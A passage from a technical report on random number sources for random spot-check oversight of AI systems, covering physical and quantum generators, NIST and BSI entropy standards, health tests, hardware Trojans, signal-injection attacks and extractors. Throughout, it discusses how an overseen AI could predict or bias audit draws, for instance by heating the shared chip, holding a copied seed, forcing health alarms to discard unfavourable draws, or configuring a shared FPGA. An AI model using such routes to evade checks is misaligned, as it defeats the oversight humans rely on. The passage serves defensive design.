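The bigger risks come from people. A thrower can influence the result by barely tumbling the die, or choose it by secretly rerolling until the wanted number comes up. Anyone in the room can read the result, and so can any program on the computer where someone types it in. Public rolls, which some election audits use, are suitable when everyone may know the result immediately.

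### Electronic noise

Dice are too slow for a system that uses thousands of random bits a second, so most devices use electrical noise. In an avalanche diode, a high reverse voltage accelerates electrons until they knock other electrons loose, which then do the same. These avalanches start at irregular times, so the current fluctuates. An amplifier enlarges the fluctuations, and a comparator outputs 1 when the voltage is above a reference level and 0 when it is below.

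*Gain-Dependent Entropy Characterization of a Zener Avalanche Noise TRNG* (Das, 2026) reports tests of such a circuit, with parts costing less than five dollars, at five amplifier settings. Each run took 400,000 samples a second for an hour, producing 1.44 billion raw bits. The output changed so slowly that neighbouring samples were the same more than 97% of the time, so Das kept only every 120th sample and ran the American entropy estimators, described below, on the remaining 12 million.

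The estimate was 0.441 bits of min-entropy per bit at the lowest setting, where the amplifier multiplied the signal by 11, and 0.832 at the highest, where it multiplied the signal by 101. To collect 256 bits of min-entropy, an operator would need about 581 of the thinned-out bits at the lowest setting and 308 at the highest. The diode type and voltage were the same throughout, so the amplifier setting alone nearly doubled the estimate.

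The paper's headline speed, 11,568 bits a second at the setting Das recommends, needs more caution. The estimate of 0.801 bits of unpredictability per bit at that setting comes from samples thinned to 3,333 a second, which together carry about 2,670 bits of unpredictability a second. The full stream might carry more, but this estimate doesn't establish that.

Temperature, ageing, the supply voltage and interference from nearby electronics can change a noise circuit's output. Someone could disturb the output by controlling the power supply or by using a transmitter near the amplifier, which boosts unwanted signals along with the noise.

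Chips often use a *ring oscillator* instead, because it needs only ordinary logic gates. It is a loop of an odd number of inverters, gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The loop has no stable state, so its output keeps flipping. Heat makes electrons move irregularly, so the length of each cycle varies slightly, which is called *timing jitter*. A second clock sets when the ring's output is read, and each reading gives one bit.

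The jitter needs time to build up. If it is 0.1% of a cycle each time round and the variations are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of cycles, so the uncertainty is 10% of a cycle after 10,000 cycles and 50% after 250,000. Reading the ring too often gives bits that depend mostly on the speeds of the two clocks, which an outsider can measure.

Temperature and supply voltage change a ring's speed, and a regular signal on the power line can synchronize several rings. An AI that runs heavy computations on the same chip changes both temperature and voltage. Its behaviour can therefore affect the source without anyone opening the device, although this doesn't let it choose the bits.

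### Light

The simplest optical source sends single photons at a half-reflecting mirror with a detector on each side, and the detector that fires decides the bit. Faster devices use many photons at once. Atoms in a laser emit some of their light spontaneously, and each of these emissions slightly shifts the phase of the beam, meaning the position of its waves. A detector can't measure phase directly, so the device that Haider and colleagues describe splits the beam, sends one half along a longer path and recombines the two. Random changes of phase during the delay then appear as changes of brightness. The longer path typically has to be several metres long and very stable.

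A source can also use *amplified spontaneous emission*, which doesn't require comparing paths. A light amplifier with no input light still emits photons spontaneously and amplifies them. The brightness of the output fluctuates very quickly, and a detector turns the fluctuations into numbers.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's *Implementation Guidelines for Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) lists ways to disturb such devices. Radio interference can force patterns into the output. Magnetic fields can upset some interferometers, which recombine beams. A change in the laser's supply voltage can distort the distribution of numbers, and strong light can stop a detector from registering quantum events. An observer may also learn something about the bits from the device's power consumption. Most of this requires someone or something near the device, or control of its power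 supply.

### Timings inside a computer

Many computers have no dedicated noise hardware. Their operating systems record the exact times of keystrokes, disk responses and arriving network packets, and mix these times into a pool. Peter and Schindler, in *Update of the AIS 20 / 31*, class these timings as *non-physical* sources because they come from system data or user activity instead of special hardware. According to ICMC's *Non-Physical Random Number Generators According to AIS 20/31* (2026), a conference talk notice, such sources are used mainly in software systems without access to an evaluated physical source. The notice gives the Linux operating system's generator as an example.

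The unpredictability lies in the last digits of each event's timing, which a distant observer cannot measure. The amount depends heavily on the setting. A server has no one typing at it, and a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) may have fewer irregular events. Two copies of the same virtual machine also start with the same pool, so they can produce the same "random" numbers until new events make their pools differ.

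Event timings are a poor source of randomness for overseeing an AI that runs on the same machine, because the AI's own file operations and network requests cause some of the events and its code can time many of the others. Properly mixing the timings keeps the AI from cancelling out events it can't observe, but a server with little activity may have few such events.

### The American method: estimate from the output

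Whoever accepts a source must decide how much min-entropy to credit it with. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018) sets out the American method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as SP 800-90B.

The developer documents the source, explains why it should be unpredictable, and claims a figure for its min-entropy. They also supply at least a million consecutive raw samples, and another thousand from each of a thousand restarts. If the developer claims that the samples are independent and all follow the same distribution, and the tests don't contradict this, the laboratory estimates min-entropy from how often the most common value appears. Otherwise it runs ten estimators and takes the lowest result. The source can't be credited with more min-entropy than the developer claims.

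One estimator is not enough. The sequence 01010101… has equal numbers of zeros and ones, so an estimate based on the most common value gives almost one bit of entropy per bit, but one based on how each bit depends on the previous bit gives almost none. Other estimators measure how soon values repeat, or how much a compression program can shorten the data.

Fixed estimators make the result reproducible. Kelsey, McKay and Turan (2015) state in *Predictive Models for Min-Entropy Estimation* that any two laboratories must get the same result from the same outputs. The method also works for sources too complicated for anyone to model, and a laboratory can produce an estimate without judging between rival accounts of the physics.

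That number can still be far off. *On the Efficient Estimation of Min-Entropy* (2020) explains that ten estimators are used because min-entropy is hard to measure accurately when samples are not independent and identically distributed. In that case, two of the ten, those based on repeats and on compression, can provably come out well below the true value. The compression estimator determined the result at every amplifier setting Das compared. At the recommended setting, 52.5% of the raw bits were ones, which would give 0.93 bits of min-entropy per bit if the bits were independent. The thinned-out bits passed the standard's independence test, but the compression estimator gave 0.801. Das used the lower figure, which is safe because an estimate that is too low only wastes bits.

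An estimate that is too high is dangerous, and even the minimum of ten estimates can be too high, because estimators use only the source's output and can't account for what someone else knows about it. The binary digits of pi would score well, although anyone who recognised them could predict every one. The output of a good deterministic generator would also score well, even if the AI had copied its seed.

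Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026) make much the same criticism in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation*. They write that trustworthy estimation requires knowledge of the underlying process, and that black-box statistics can serve only as a "sanity check". Their criticism is especially significant because several of them also wrote SP 800-90B. It applies to only part of that standard, which also asks for a technical account of the source, but it means that this account should carry more weight than the statistical score.

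### The German method: model the physics

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has guidelines, known together as AIS 20/31, that have been in use since 1999 for deterministic generators and 2001 for physical ones (Schindler, 2023, *Overview of AIS 20/31*). They require the developer of a physical source to supply a *stochastic model*, which *Use of Stochastic Models in RBG standards* (Mittmann, 2023) defines as a mathematical description of the noise source in random variables. The model must be based on an understanding of the source and allow an evaluator to verify a lower limit on its entropy.

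For example, suppose the cycle lengths of the ring oscillator above vary independently, following a normal distribution, and the output is 1 for half of each cycle. An evaluator can then calculate how well someone could predict the next bit if they knew exactly where the ring was in its cycle at the last reading. If 10,000 cycles pass between readings, the guess is right with probability 98.8% in the worst case, leaving 0.018 bits of min-entropy. With 250,000 cycles, the probability falls to about 50.5%, leaving 0.987 bits. Measurements then test the model's assumptions, such as whether the jitter is as large as claimed and whether successive variations are independent.

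This calculation accounts for a guesser who knows more than the past bits, which an estimator working on the output can't do. It also gives the designer a reason to choose 250,000 cycles over 10,000.

For the class of physical source called PTG.2, the developer can meet the entropy requirement by showing at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy or 0.9998 bits of Shannon entropy per output bit. If the bits are independent, the min-entropy option allows the more common value to appear at most about 50.7% of the time. SP 800-90B sets no such minimum. Das's circuit, at 0.832 bits of min-entropy or less in the main series of runs, would need further processing to reach the German minimum. It would also need a model. The evaluator also runs a fixed set of statistical tests on the output. Barker and colleagues explain that these tests can refute an entropy claim but cannot verify it.

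A model can also be wrong. In the usual account of an avalanche circuit, the amplified noise produces bits by crossing the comparator's threshold. In Das's five main configurations, the noise never crossed the threshold, but it came close enough to make the comparator unstable, so the comparator switched back and forth. A smaller capacitor produced real crossings. A model based on the usual account would therefore have described the wrong mechanism in those five configurations, even if its predictions happened to fit some of the output.

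Das also replaced the diode with a steady voltage, and the rate of switching fell by about 97%. Experiments like this show where the bits come from, which is impossible to determine from the finished circuit's output, however much is collected.

No one can write down a credible probability distribution for the network traffic and disk activity of every server, and AIS 20/31 doesn't require one for non-physical sources like these. A generator that relies on such sources must collect at least 240 bits of min-entropy from each of two noise sources that work on different principles before it produces its first output. The developer still has to justify the entropy estimates, which depend on assumptions about what an attacker can observe.

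A physical source can satisfy both schemes. One validated under the American scheme can also qualify as PTG.2 under the German scheme if it meets the German entropy limit, the distribution of its raw output stays stable over short periods, the developer supplies a stochastic model, and the source passes the German tests. A PTG.2 source must pass the estimators to be validated under the American scheme. Both schemes require tests during operation. For a draw that an AI has reason to predict, a model of the physics is a better basis than the estimators for deciding how much entropy to credit to the source, but the estimators can still lower that amount.

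### Noise that an outsider may know

ETSI's non-binding guidelines apply this concern about outside knowledge to quantum devices. A quantum generator's raw output mixes quantum noise with classical noise from its electronics, power supply and surroundings. ETSI advises against assuming that an attacker can't predict the classical noise, even though the manufacturer may be unable to. Only the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows the classical noise should count.

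In one of ETSI's examples, a device prepares a quantum particle so that a measurement should give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Noise of strength p, between 0 and 1, disturbs the preparation. The output stays exactly balanced for every p, so its min-entropy looks like a full bit. For an outsider with complete knowledge of the noise, the remaining min-entropy is

1 − 2 log₂(√(1 − p/2) + √(p/2)).

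With p = 0.1, this comes to only 0.48 bits. One can picture the noise as tilting each particle, half the time towards 0 and half towards 1. The tilts cancel out in the totals, but an outsider who knows each tilt's direction guesses right about 72% of the time. If the measurement is equally noisy, no unpredictability remains once p reaches about 0.29. ETSI notes that this is a worst-case kind of noise and that the gap may be much smaller in a real device.

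ETSI criticises SP 800-90B because its estimators measure the output's entropy without regard to what an outsider knows. ETSI recommends that manufacturers base their claims on a physical model of the device, and that the device keep measuring the quantities in the model, since a claim that holds at one temperature may fail at another.

The guidelines also say that an AI can't predict the quantum process itself, but could learn regularities in the classical noise or link power use to particular outputs. ETSI expects this to be difficult and slow even for an advanced AI, but gives no experimental evidence. That judgement would matter most if a capable AI had long access to a device's output and power readings.

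An ETSI appendix describes a quantum source whose output failed many statistical tests. In a sample of 27 million blocks of 128 bits, about one block in 5.5 was a repeat. Even a single repeat would be almost impossible if the blocks were truly random. After a filter removed the repeats, the output clearly passed 17 of 19 tests and had weak results on the other two. ETSI presents the filter as a remedy for sources used in simulations, where balanced numbers are enough. It would be unsuitable for a draw because it hides the fault without fixing it.

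A quantum label is therefore weak evidence that a device's output is unpredictable. BSI's *Quantum Random Number Generators* rejects the claim that these devices are secure because they rest on natural laws, and treats them as a kind of physical generator, not necessarily better than the others. ETSI warns that some products sold as quantum rely on thermal noise or other classical effects. Mark Pecen, who chairs ETSI's quantum committee, says that "secure randomness rests on the integrity of the entire implementation" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues*).

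For an oversight scheme, the choice of source depends more on what the AI can observe or influence than on the physics. A team that needs one 256-bit seed a day can get it by rolling a die 100 times in a room with no cameras or networked equipment, although the computer that receives the seed still needs protection. A service that needs fresh physical randomness for every item has to use a hardware generator. It should prefer a device that has a published physical model, runs on a power supply the AI doesn't control, and is kept away from the machine where the AI runs.

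## Testing the source, and what tests miss when it is tampered with

A laboratory estimates a source's min-entropy once, but the device may run for years afterwards, while its parts age, the temperature changes and someone may tamper with it. SP 800-90B therefore requires *health tests*, automatic checks on the raw bits that raise an alarm when the source stops behaving as the estimate assumed. They run at start-up, on at least 1,024 consecutive samples, and then for as long as the source is in use.

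A health test has to check for departures from the source's own normal behaviour. Sönmez Turan and colleagues explain that the usual statistical tests for randomness are unsuitable for this because they check for any departure from fair, independent bits. Most physical sources depart from that even when they work properly, so they would almost always fail.

### The two standard health tests

The *repetition count test* looks for a source that has become stuck on one value. If a source really has H bits of min-entropy per sample, the probability of n identical samples in a row is at most 2^(−H(n−1)). The designer chooses an acceptable probability of a false alarm, α, and the alarm sounds when the same value appears C times in a row, where

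C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With H = 0.5 and α = 2^−20, or about one in a million, C is 1 + 20/0.5 = 41. A source with 2 bits per sample should repeat itself less, so its cutoff is only 11.

The right α depends on the speed of the source. At a million samples a second, an α of 2^−20 allows up to about one false alarm a second, while 2^−40 allows at most about one every 13 days. The standard recommends a value between these two. Lowering α from 2^−20 to 2^−40 raises the cutoff for the 0.5-bit source from 41 to 81.

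This test detects a dead source almost at once, but it can be very slow to detect a weakened one. Sönmez Turan and colleagues give the example of a source with 8 bits per sample and a cutoff of six. Suppose it deteriorates until each sample has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the one before. It has then lost half its min-entropy, but the five matches in a row needed to reach the cutoff still happen only about once in a million samples.

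The *adaptive proportion test* catches this kind of loss better. It takes one sample and counts how often the same value appears in a window of samples (1,024 if the source produces single bits). For fair bits the count averages about 512, and with α = 2^−20 the test raises an alarm at 589. The cutoff rises to 664 for a source with 0.8 bits of min-entropy per sample and to 941 for one with 0.2.

A source that alternates perfectly, 01010101…, passes both tests because it never repeats a value and its count is exactly 512. The standard gives a pattern like this as an example of a failure that the two tests don't cover. It requires a manufacturer that knows or suspects its source can fail in such a way to add a test for that failure, and says these extra tests should also cover failures that an attack might cause. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, runs two more tests on its raw bits,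 according to its *Theory of Operation*. The bucket test counts how often short groups of bits appear, and the Markov test checks how each bit depends on the one before, so it can catch alternation.

The adaptive proportion test also becomes too lenient when a source has a low entropy estimate for some reason other than uneven proportions. In Das's avalanche circuit, for example, zeros and ones were nearly balanced at the recommended setting, but the estimate of about 0.8 bits puts the cutoff at 664. The share of ones could rise to 58% and still raise an alarm in fewer than one window in 100,000.

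Manufacturers may replace the two standard tests with their own. If the source loses half its min-entropy, the replacement tests need only a 50% chance of detecting the loss within 50,000 samples. This requirement is far too crude to protect a random check directly, since the scheme in the earlier example with a 6% check rate could tolerate a shortfall of only about 0.015 bits. A designer therefore has to collect more raw bits than the estimate requires and use an extractor to even them out.

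Continuous tests don't have to delay the source's output, so some bad bits may already be in use when the alarm sounds. An operator who uses the bits for draws can avoid this by holding each batch until its tests have finished. If operators discard and repeat a draw after every alarm, an AI that can disturb the source after learning the outcome can set off an alarm to get rid of any draw that is unfavorable to it.

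### Why no test can prove that bits are unpredictable

Suppose a perfect source fills a disk with random bits, an AI obtains a copy, and an operator later uses the disk to decide which items to check. The bits are the same whether or not the copy exists, so any test of them must give the same result either way, however much computing power it uses. But the AI with the copy knows every draw in advance, so no test of the bits can prove that they are unpredictable.

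With a deterministic generator, the AI needs only the seed to predict the output, rather than a copy of the disk. The 15 tests in NIST's SP 800-22 suite check properties such as the balance of zeros and ones, the lengths of runs and repeating patterns. A good generator passes them as often as a perfect physical source does, even if the AI holds the seed.

### An altered chip that passes its tests

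*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) shows how a dishonest factory could build this problem into a chip using a *hardware Trojan*, a malicious change to a circuit. The Trojan alters a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In that design, a noise source seeds a deterministic generator, which keeps 256 bits of secret state and produces 128-bit numbers. The Trojan changes a few transistors in each affected storage cell, which fixes 224 of the secret bits at values the attacker knows and leaves only 32 free to vary.

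An output of the original design could be any of 2^128 possibilities. The altered design leaves about 4.3 billion for someone who knows the fixed values, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. The output looks random to everyone else because the generator uses AES, a standard cipher that gives unrelated outputs even for inputs that differ in only a few bits. In an extended version of the paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) report that the output passed the whole NIST suite.

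A test for repeated 128-bit numbers could have found this fault. Because only 2^32 outputs were possible, an evaluator would have an even chance of finding a repeat after about 77,000 outputs, or roughly 10 million bits. The NIST suite doesn't include that test. Becker and colleagues also point out that a Trojan that leaves more bits free is harder to detect, although its owner then has to guess more bits.

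The altered design also passes its self-test, which feeds the generator a known input at each power-up and compares a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. An accidental defect would almost certainly change the checksum, but someone who designs an alteration around the test can make the checksum match.

Photographs of the chip's layers don't help much either, because the alteration changes the chemical treatment of the transistors and leaves the wiring unchanged. Becker and colleagues thought special equipment might eventually reveal such changes, but judged this impractical for a chip with millions of transistors.

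The attacker must control manufacturing and know both the design and its tests in detail. In 2013 the researchers said that nobody had yet found a real hardware Trojan outside academic work, and their own was a modified design, not a modified Intel product. Their Trojan is evidence about what tests can miss, but little evidence about how likely a purchased chip is to contain one.

### A disturbed quantum source

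Becker's alteration leaves the noise source alone and weakens the processing that follows it. In *Statistical Invisibility of a Physical Attack on QRNGs After Randomness Extraction*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the source instead. They built a quantum generator based on amplified spontaneous emission and added a regular electrical signal to the current that drives its light source, to try to make the signal affect the light's brightness more than the quantum fluctuations did.

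They then compared the raw bits with the bits that the injected signal alone would have produced. At the most effective strength, the correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical sequences. If zeros and ones are about equally common, somebody who knew the signal could correctly guess roughly 96% of the raw bits.

The NIST suite easily detected the disturbance in the raw bits. Two of its 15 tests didn't apply to this data, and the disturbed bits failed all of the other 13. The undisturbed raw bits failed two, which is normal for a physical source.

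The researchers then applied Toeplitz hashing to both sets of raw bits. In this extractor, each output bit records whether a selection of the raw bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It turned every 2,048 raw bits into 1,024 output bits. After this step both sets passed all 15 tests, so the results no longer distinguished the disturbed source from the healthy one.

Anyone who tests a generator should therefore test the raw bits, because an extractor can hide a fault in the source without restoring the missing unpredictability. Chen and colleagues criticise existing standards for concentrating on the statistics of the numbers produced. The criticism is fair for reliance on SP 800-22, but less so for SP 800-90B, which already requires health tests on the raw bits before any processing. The paper doesn't report running those tests. The injected signal changed slowly compared with the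 sampling rate, so the disturbed bits probably contained long runs of the same value, which a repetition count test with a cutoff of 41 would probably have caught.

The experiment also did not establish how predictable the final output was. Chen and colleagues call the disturbed raw data predictable for all practical purposes, but they did not estimate how much min-entropy remained. If the 4% of guesses that were wrong occurred independently, each raw bit would still have about 0.06 bits of min-entropy, and a block of 2,048 would have about 130. That is much too little to produce 1,024 nearly uniform output bits, although nobody could guess the block by trying every possibility. A draw that used only a few dozen output bits from each block might still be sound. If the wrong guesses were clustered in predictable places, the min-entropy could be far lower.

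The paper also suggests that completely predictable raw bits would pass in the same way. This is true of some inputs, such as the output of a good deterministic generator, but not all. If the source were stuck on a single value, an extractor with a fixed seed would receive the same block and produce the same output every time, which the suite would detect.

The researchers connected a signal generator to the drive current of their own laboratory device, which required much more access than an AI or an outsider would normally have. They argue that the same approach would work on generators based on laser phase noise, but they support this with a mathematical model rather than an experiment.

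Testing raw bits would not have exposed Becker's Trojan, because the noise source in that design works properly. An operator who can record the raw bits could repeat the deterministic processing on another machine and compare the results, but chips don't always give access to the raw bits. NIST requires manufacturers to provide this access for validation testing, but lets them disable it afterwards. Intel left ordinary test ports out of its design because an attacker could use them too.

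### Interference with ring oscillators

Long before the quantum experiment, Markettos and Moore (2009), in *The Frequency Injection Attack on Ring-Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generators*, used the power supply to disturb generators that compare ring oscillators. Rings that run independently drift relative to each other as their timing jitter builds up, and this drift supplies the randomness. A regular signal on the power supply can synchronize the rings. Any jitter in that signal then affects all of them equally, so comparing them yields almost no randomness.

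One target was a secure microcontroller that manufacturers had used in cash machines. It could use 64 bits from its generator as an encryption key, which should allow about 18 billion billion possible keys. Markettos and Moore estimated from patterns in the disturbed output that about 3,300 remained, or less than 12 bits. The supply voltage stayed within the chip's specified range, and the chip never reported a fault.

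Markettos and Moore also tested a bank card issued in 2004. The NIST suite gives 188 results, because some of its tests have many variants. The card's generator normally failed one of them, but it failed 160 during the interference, while the card continued to carry out transactions. Unlike in the quantum experiment, tests of the output did reveal the problem, but only to someone who collected more than a billion bits during the interference. In a separate experiment with simple logic chips, they saw two rings drift past each other normally when there was no signal and lock together when there was one. A periodic inspection made without the signal could therefore find nothing wrong with a generator that had been predictable on the day of an important draw.

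Both attacks needed access to the target's power supply, which for the card meant a modified card reader. A later presentation, *EM Attacks on TRNG*, lists other limits. The method had only worked on generators with two rings, it required changes to the circuit board, and a designer could filter the power line.

Later experiments removed some of these limits. *Electromagnetic Attacks on Ring Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generator* describes how an electromagnetic field strongly affected a generator with fifty rings, without electrical contact. The attacker must still be very close. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), a survey of signal injection, reports that experiments aimed at particular parts of a chip needed a probe about a tenth of a millimetre from its packaging. It also describes an experiment in which Osuka and colleagues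 biased a simple two-ring generator with a probe around its power cable, 40 centimetres from the rings.

None of the attacks on generators in that survey had worked from the mains side of the power supply, where the equipment that converts and regulates the voltage stands in the way. The survey lists whether such an attack could work as an open question. This is some reassurance about an AI that controls a building's power but can't reach the low-voltage wiring inside the device, though nobody had shown that the attack was impossible.

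Quantum generators are also vulnerable to electromagnetic interference because they rely on sensitive electronics. Smith, Marangon and Lucamarini (2021) report in *Out-of-Band Electromagnetic Injection Attack on a Quantum Random Number Generator* that an adversary could use such interference to gain full control of a generator's output.

### Attacks from the same chip

An AI is more likely to be able to run something on the generator's hardware than to hold a probe next to it. The research on this concerns *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can configure after manufacture. Cloud companies rent them out, and several customers could share one chip. Each would have a separate area, but all would draw power from the same network inside the chip.

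Koyen, Peetermans and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Hardware Random Number Generators in a Multi-Tenant Scenario*, assumed an attacker who had no physical access and could place circuits only in one area while the generator ran in another. They tried changing the voltage, locking the rings, and observing a replica of the generator. *Attacks on Lightweight Hardware-Based Security Primitives* (2020), a survey, reports that changing the voltage worked best.

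Mahmoud and Stojilovic (2019) had already attacked a different ring-based generator from a neighbouring area of the same chip. The generator's output became biased and failed randomness tests during the attack, then recovered. This confirms that temporary interference is a problem even when the attacker never touches the equipment.

A generator that the manufacturer builds into the chip as a fixed block isn't necessarily safe either. *Breaking an FPGA-Integrated NIST SP 800-193 Compliant TRNG Hard-IP Core* reports that circuits in the programmable part of a chip reduced the true randomness of such a block. The standard in the title, SP 800-193, covers firmware protection, so compliance with it is little evidence of an entropy source's quality.

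These attackers could design circuits to disturb the voltage. An AI that only runs ordinary programs on a processor has much less control over the voltage, and these experiments don't show that such programs could bias a generator on the same chip. But an AI with permission to configure an FPGA has the access that Koyen and colleagues assumed, so operators should not put the generator for a draw on that chip.

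### Which defences have measurements behind them

Markettos and Moore suggested smoothing or regulating the supply voltage, adding shielding, and building more symmetrical rings, which should be harder to synchronize. They didn't measure how well any of these would work. They also noted that a generator that detected interference directly and shut down at every sign of it might not comply with regulations, which require electronic devices to keep working through some interference.

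Chen and colleagues recommend monitoring the physical source in real time, but didn't build a monitor. The 2020 survey of attacks describes one that was tested experimentally. The monitor's designers identified which statistical features of a generator matter most, then tracked them while the generator ran. They tried the method on a ring-oscillator generator and on one that measures timing with a chain of logic gates, and reported that it detected attacks and failures effectively. However, an attacker who knows which features the monitor tracks could look for interference that leaves them unchanged. The survey also describes a ring design that relies on jitter accumulated over many cycles, which makes it less vulnerable to signals on the power supply than designs that rely on jitter at a single instant.

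## Extracting nearly uniform bits from an imperfect source

A source that passes its health tests still produces uneven and partly predictable bits. Das's avalanche circuit, for example, had an estimated 0.8 bits of min-entropy per raw bit at the recommended setting, but a random check needs bits much closer to uniform. An extractor can turn the raw bits into nearly uniform ones. How well this works depends on the flaws in the raw bits, and especially on whether someone who knows the extractor can influence them.

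### Von Neumann's pairs

In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann found a way to get fair bits from a biased coin. As *Correlations and Bias in Deterministic Extraction* (2012) explains, it works if the flips are independent and all have the same bias, even if the bias is unknown. The method reads the flips in pairs, outputs 1 for heads then tails and 0 for tails then heads, and discards any pair that shows the same side twice. If heads has probability p, each of the two mixed pairs has probability p(1 − p), so 1 and 0 are exactly equally likely.

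The method is slow. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, 48% of pairs are mixed, which gives 0.24 output bits per flip. Each flip has about 0.74 bits of min-entropy, so the method wastes about two thirds of it.

Barak, Shaltiel and Tromer (2003) report in *True Random Number Generators Secure in a Changing Environment* that Intel used this method in a hardware generator, and they warn that it may fail if the bits are correlated or have different biases. Suppose the first flip of each pair lands heads 60% of the time and the second only 40%, perhaps because of interference that alternates from one sample to the next. Heads then tails has a probability of 0.36, and tails then heads 0.16, so about 69% of the extractor's output bits are 1, a larger bias than either flip had.

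### Bits that lean on earlier bits

In the 1980s Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani studied sources whose bias can change with every bit. The next bit is 1 with a probability between (1 − δ)/2 and (1 + δ)/2, and the exact probability may depend on all the earlier bits. With δ = 0.2, the range is 40% to 60%. It is as if an adversary had two coins, one favouring heads and the other tails, and looked at the earlier results before choosing which to flip next.

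If 100 independent flips each land heads 60% of the time, the chance of an even number of heads differs from one half by less than 1 in 10^70. But the adversary with two coins can wait until the last flip, check whether the number of heads so far is odd or even, and pick the coin that favours the result it wants. It then succeeds 60% of the time, so the parity of 100 flips is no fairer than one flip.

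Santha and Vazirani proved that every other fixed function has the same weakness. *No Deterministic Extraction from Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2012) gives a short proof by Reingold, Vadhan and Wigderson. Any function that turns n-bit strings into one bit must give the same output, say 0, for at least half of the strings. Let S be a set of exactly half of all strings, each with output 0. If the source picks evenly from S with probability 60% and evenly from the other strings with probability 40%, the output is 0 at least 60% of the time.

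This source obeys the limit on bias. A string in S is 1.5 times as likely as a string outside it, and no two strings differ in probability by a larger factor. So even someone who knew every other bit could guess the remaining one correctly at most 60% of the time. Gavinsky and Pudlák (2019), in *Santha-Vazirani sources, deterministic condensers and very strong extractors*, call a source that meets this stricter condition a strong Santha-Vazirani source.

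The source in the proof also has almost full min-entropy. No string has a probability above 1.2/2^n, so the min-entropy is at most log₂ 1.2 (about 0.26) bits below the maximum, however long the strings are. Collecting more raw bits therefore doesn't help against an adversary of this kind.

*On the Impossibility of Cryptography with Tamperable Randomness* (Austrin, Chung and colleagues, 2014) showed that an adversary needs only modest computing power to produce such a source. The adversary sees the bits as they appear and gets to replace each one with independent probability p, without knowing the later bits. It can bias any yes-or-no function that it can compute efficiently. By the paper's formula, an adversary with p = 0.2 can cut a check rate of 6% to about 4.8%, whichever function turns the bits into a decision. That is below the 5% threshold in the earlier example, so cheating becomes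 worthwhile.

### Why one function cannot serve every source

Every bit from a Santha-Vazirani source has some randomness, but if we know only a source's min-entropy, a fixed function can fail completely. As in the earlier example with two-bit strings, a source can be uniform over the strings for which a one-bit function gives its more common output. For n-bit strings, that source has at least n − 1 bits of min-entropy, but the function's output never changes.

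Limits on the adversary's computing power help only under demanding conditions. Trevisan and Vadhan (2000), in *Extracting Randomness from Samplable Distributions*, found that no fixed extractor works if whoever shapes the source has more computing power than the extractor. As *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) points out, this approach requires the user to know the adversary's running time in advance and to compute for longer. The overseer of a highly capable AI is unlikely to meet both requirements.

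Many designers use a cryptographic hash function as a fixed extractor. Barak, Shaltiel and Tromer observed that research on hash functions had mostly tested properties other than extraction, such as how hard it is to find two inputs with the same output. Even if the hash function is ideal, an adversary who controls the source and can evaluate the hash can generate several samples and submit the one with the most convenient result. With two samples, a 1% chance of a check falls to 0.01%, as it does when operators redo a draw.

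*Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* accepts this weakness and guarantees output with slightly less than full min-entropy. Other designs guarantee uniform output by restricting how the adversary may use the hash, but the paper notes that such restrictions are usually impossible to enforce on a malicious party.

### The leftover hash lemma

A seeded extractor avoids these results by using a random seed to choose the function. The adversary may know the whole family of functions, but the source's behaviour must not depend on which one the seed selects. A suitable family is *universal*, meaning that for any two different inputs, a randomly chosen function gives both the same v-bit output with probability at most 1 in 2^v.

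The *leftover hash lemma* gives the number of bits that such a family can extract. As Barak, Dodis and colleagues (2011), in *Leftover Hash Lemma, Revisited*, state it, if the source has k bits of min-entropy, the output is within statistical distance ε of uniform as long as its length v satisfies

v ≤ k − 2 log₂(1/ε).

With 384 bits of min-entropy and an error of ε = 2^−64, v can be as large as 384 − 128 = 256. A source with 0.801 bits of min-entropy per raw bit would need to supply 480 raw bits. The guarantee holds even against someone who sees the seed, provided the source didn't depend on the seed.

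The proof starts with two independent samples from the source. They are identical with probability at most 2^−k. If they differ, a random function gives them the same output with probability at most 2^−v. The total chance of matching outputs is at most 2^−v + 2^−k. Uniform outputs match with probability 2^−v, the lowest possible value, and only a nearly uniform distribution comes close to it. The distance from uniform, ε, shrinks with the square root of the excess over 2^−v, so halving ε requires two more bits of min-entropy.

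Losing 128 bits is a serious drawback when the source is slow, and Barak, Dodis and colleagues call the loss too large for many applications. For an oversight scheme, the lost bits are a useful safety margin. If a million draws each use a fresh 256-bit output, the errors add up to at most about 2^−44, or 1 in 18 trillion. If the source had only 300 bits of min-entropy instead of 384, the error for one output would still be at most 2^−22, or about 1 in 4 million. With 256 bits or fewer, the lemma would give no useful bound on the error.

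Toeplitz hashing, the extractor that Chen and colleagues applied to their disturbed quantum source, is a universal family. Each output bit is 1 if a selection of the raw bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number, and the seed determines which raw bits are selected. For example, with four raw bits, two output bits and the seed 10110, the first four seed bits, 1011, select the first, third and fourth raw bits. The four seed bits starting one place later, 0110, select the second and third. If the raw bits are 1101, the first selection contains two ones and gives 0, and the second contains a single one and gives 1, so the output is 01.

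Because neighbouring selections overlap in this way, the seed needs only one bit fewer than the input and output combined. Turning 480 raw bits into 256 takes a 735-bit seed. Choosing every selection separately would take a seed of 122,880 bits.

### Keeping the seed independent

Using 735 perfectly random bits to produce 256 is worthwhile because the 735 bits are a reusable seed. Someone can generate the seed once by flipping a fair coin, and the extractor can then use it for any number of raw blocks. Each block must still have enough min-entropy given the seed and all the earlier blocks.

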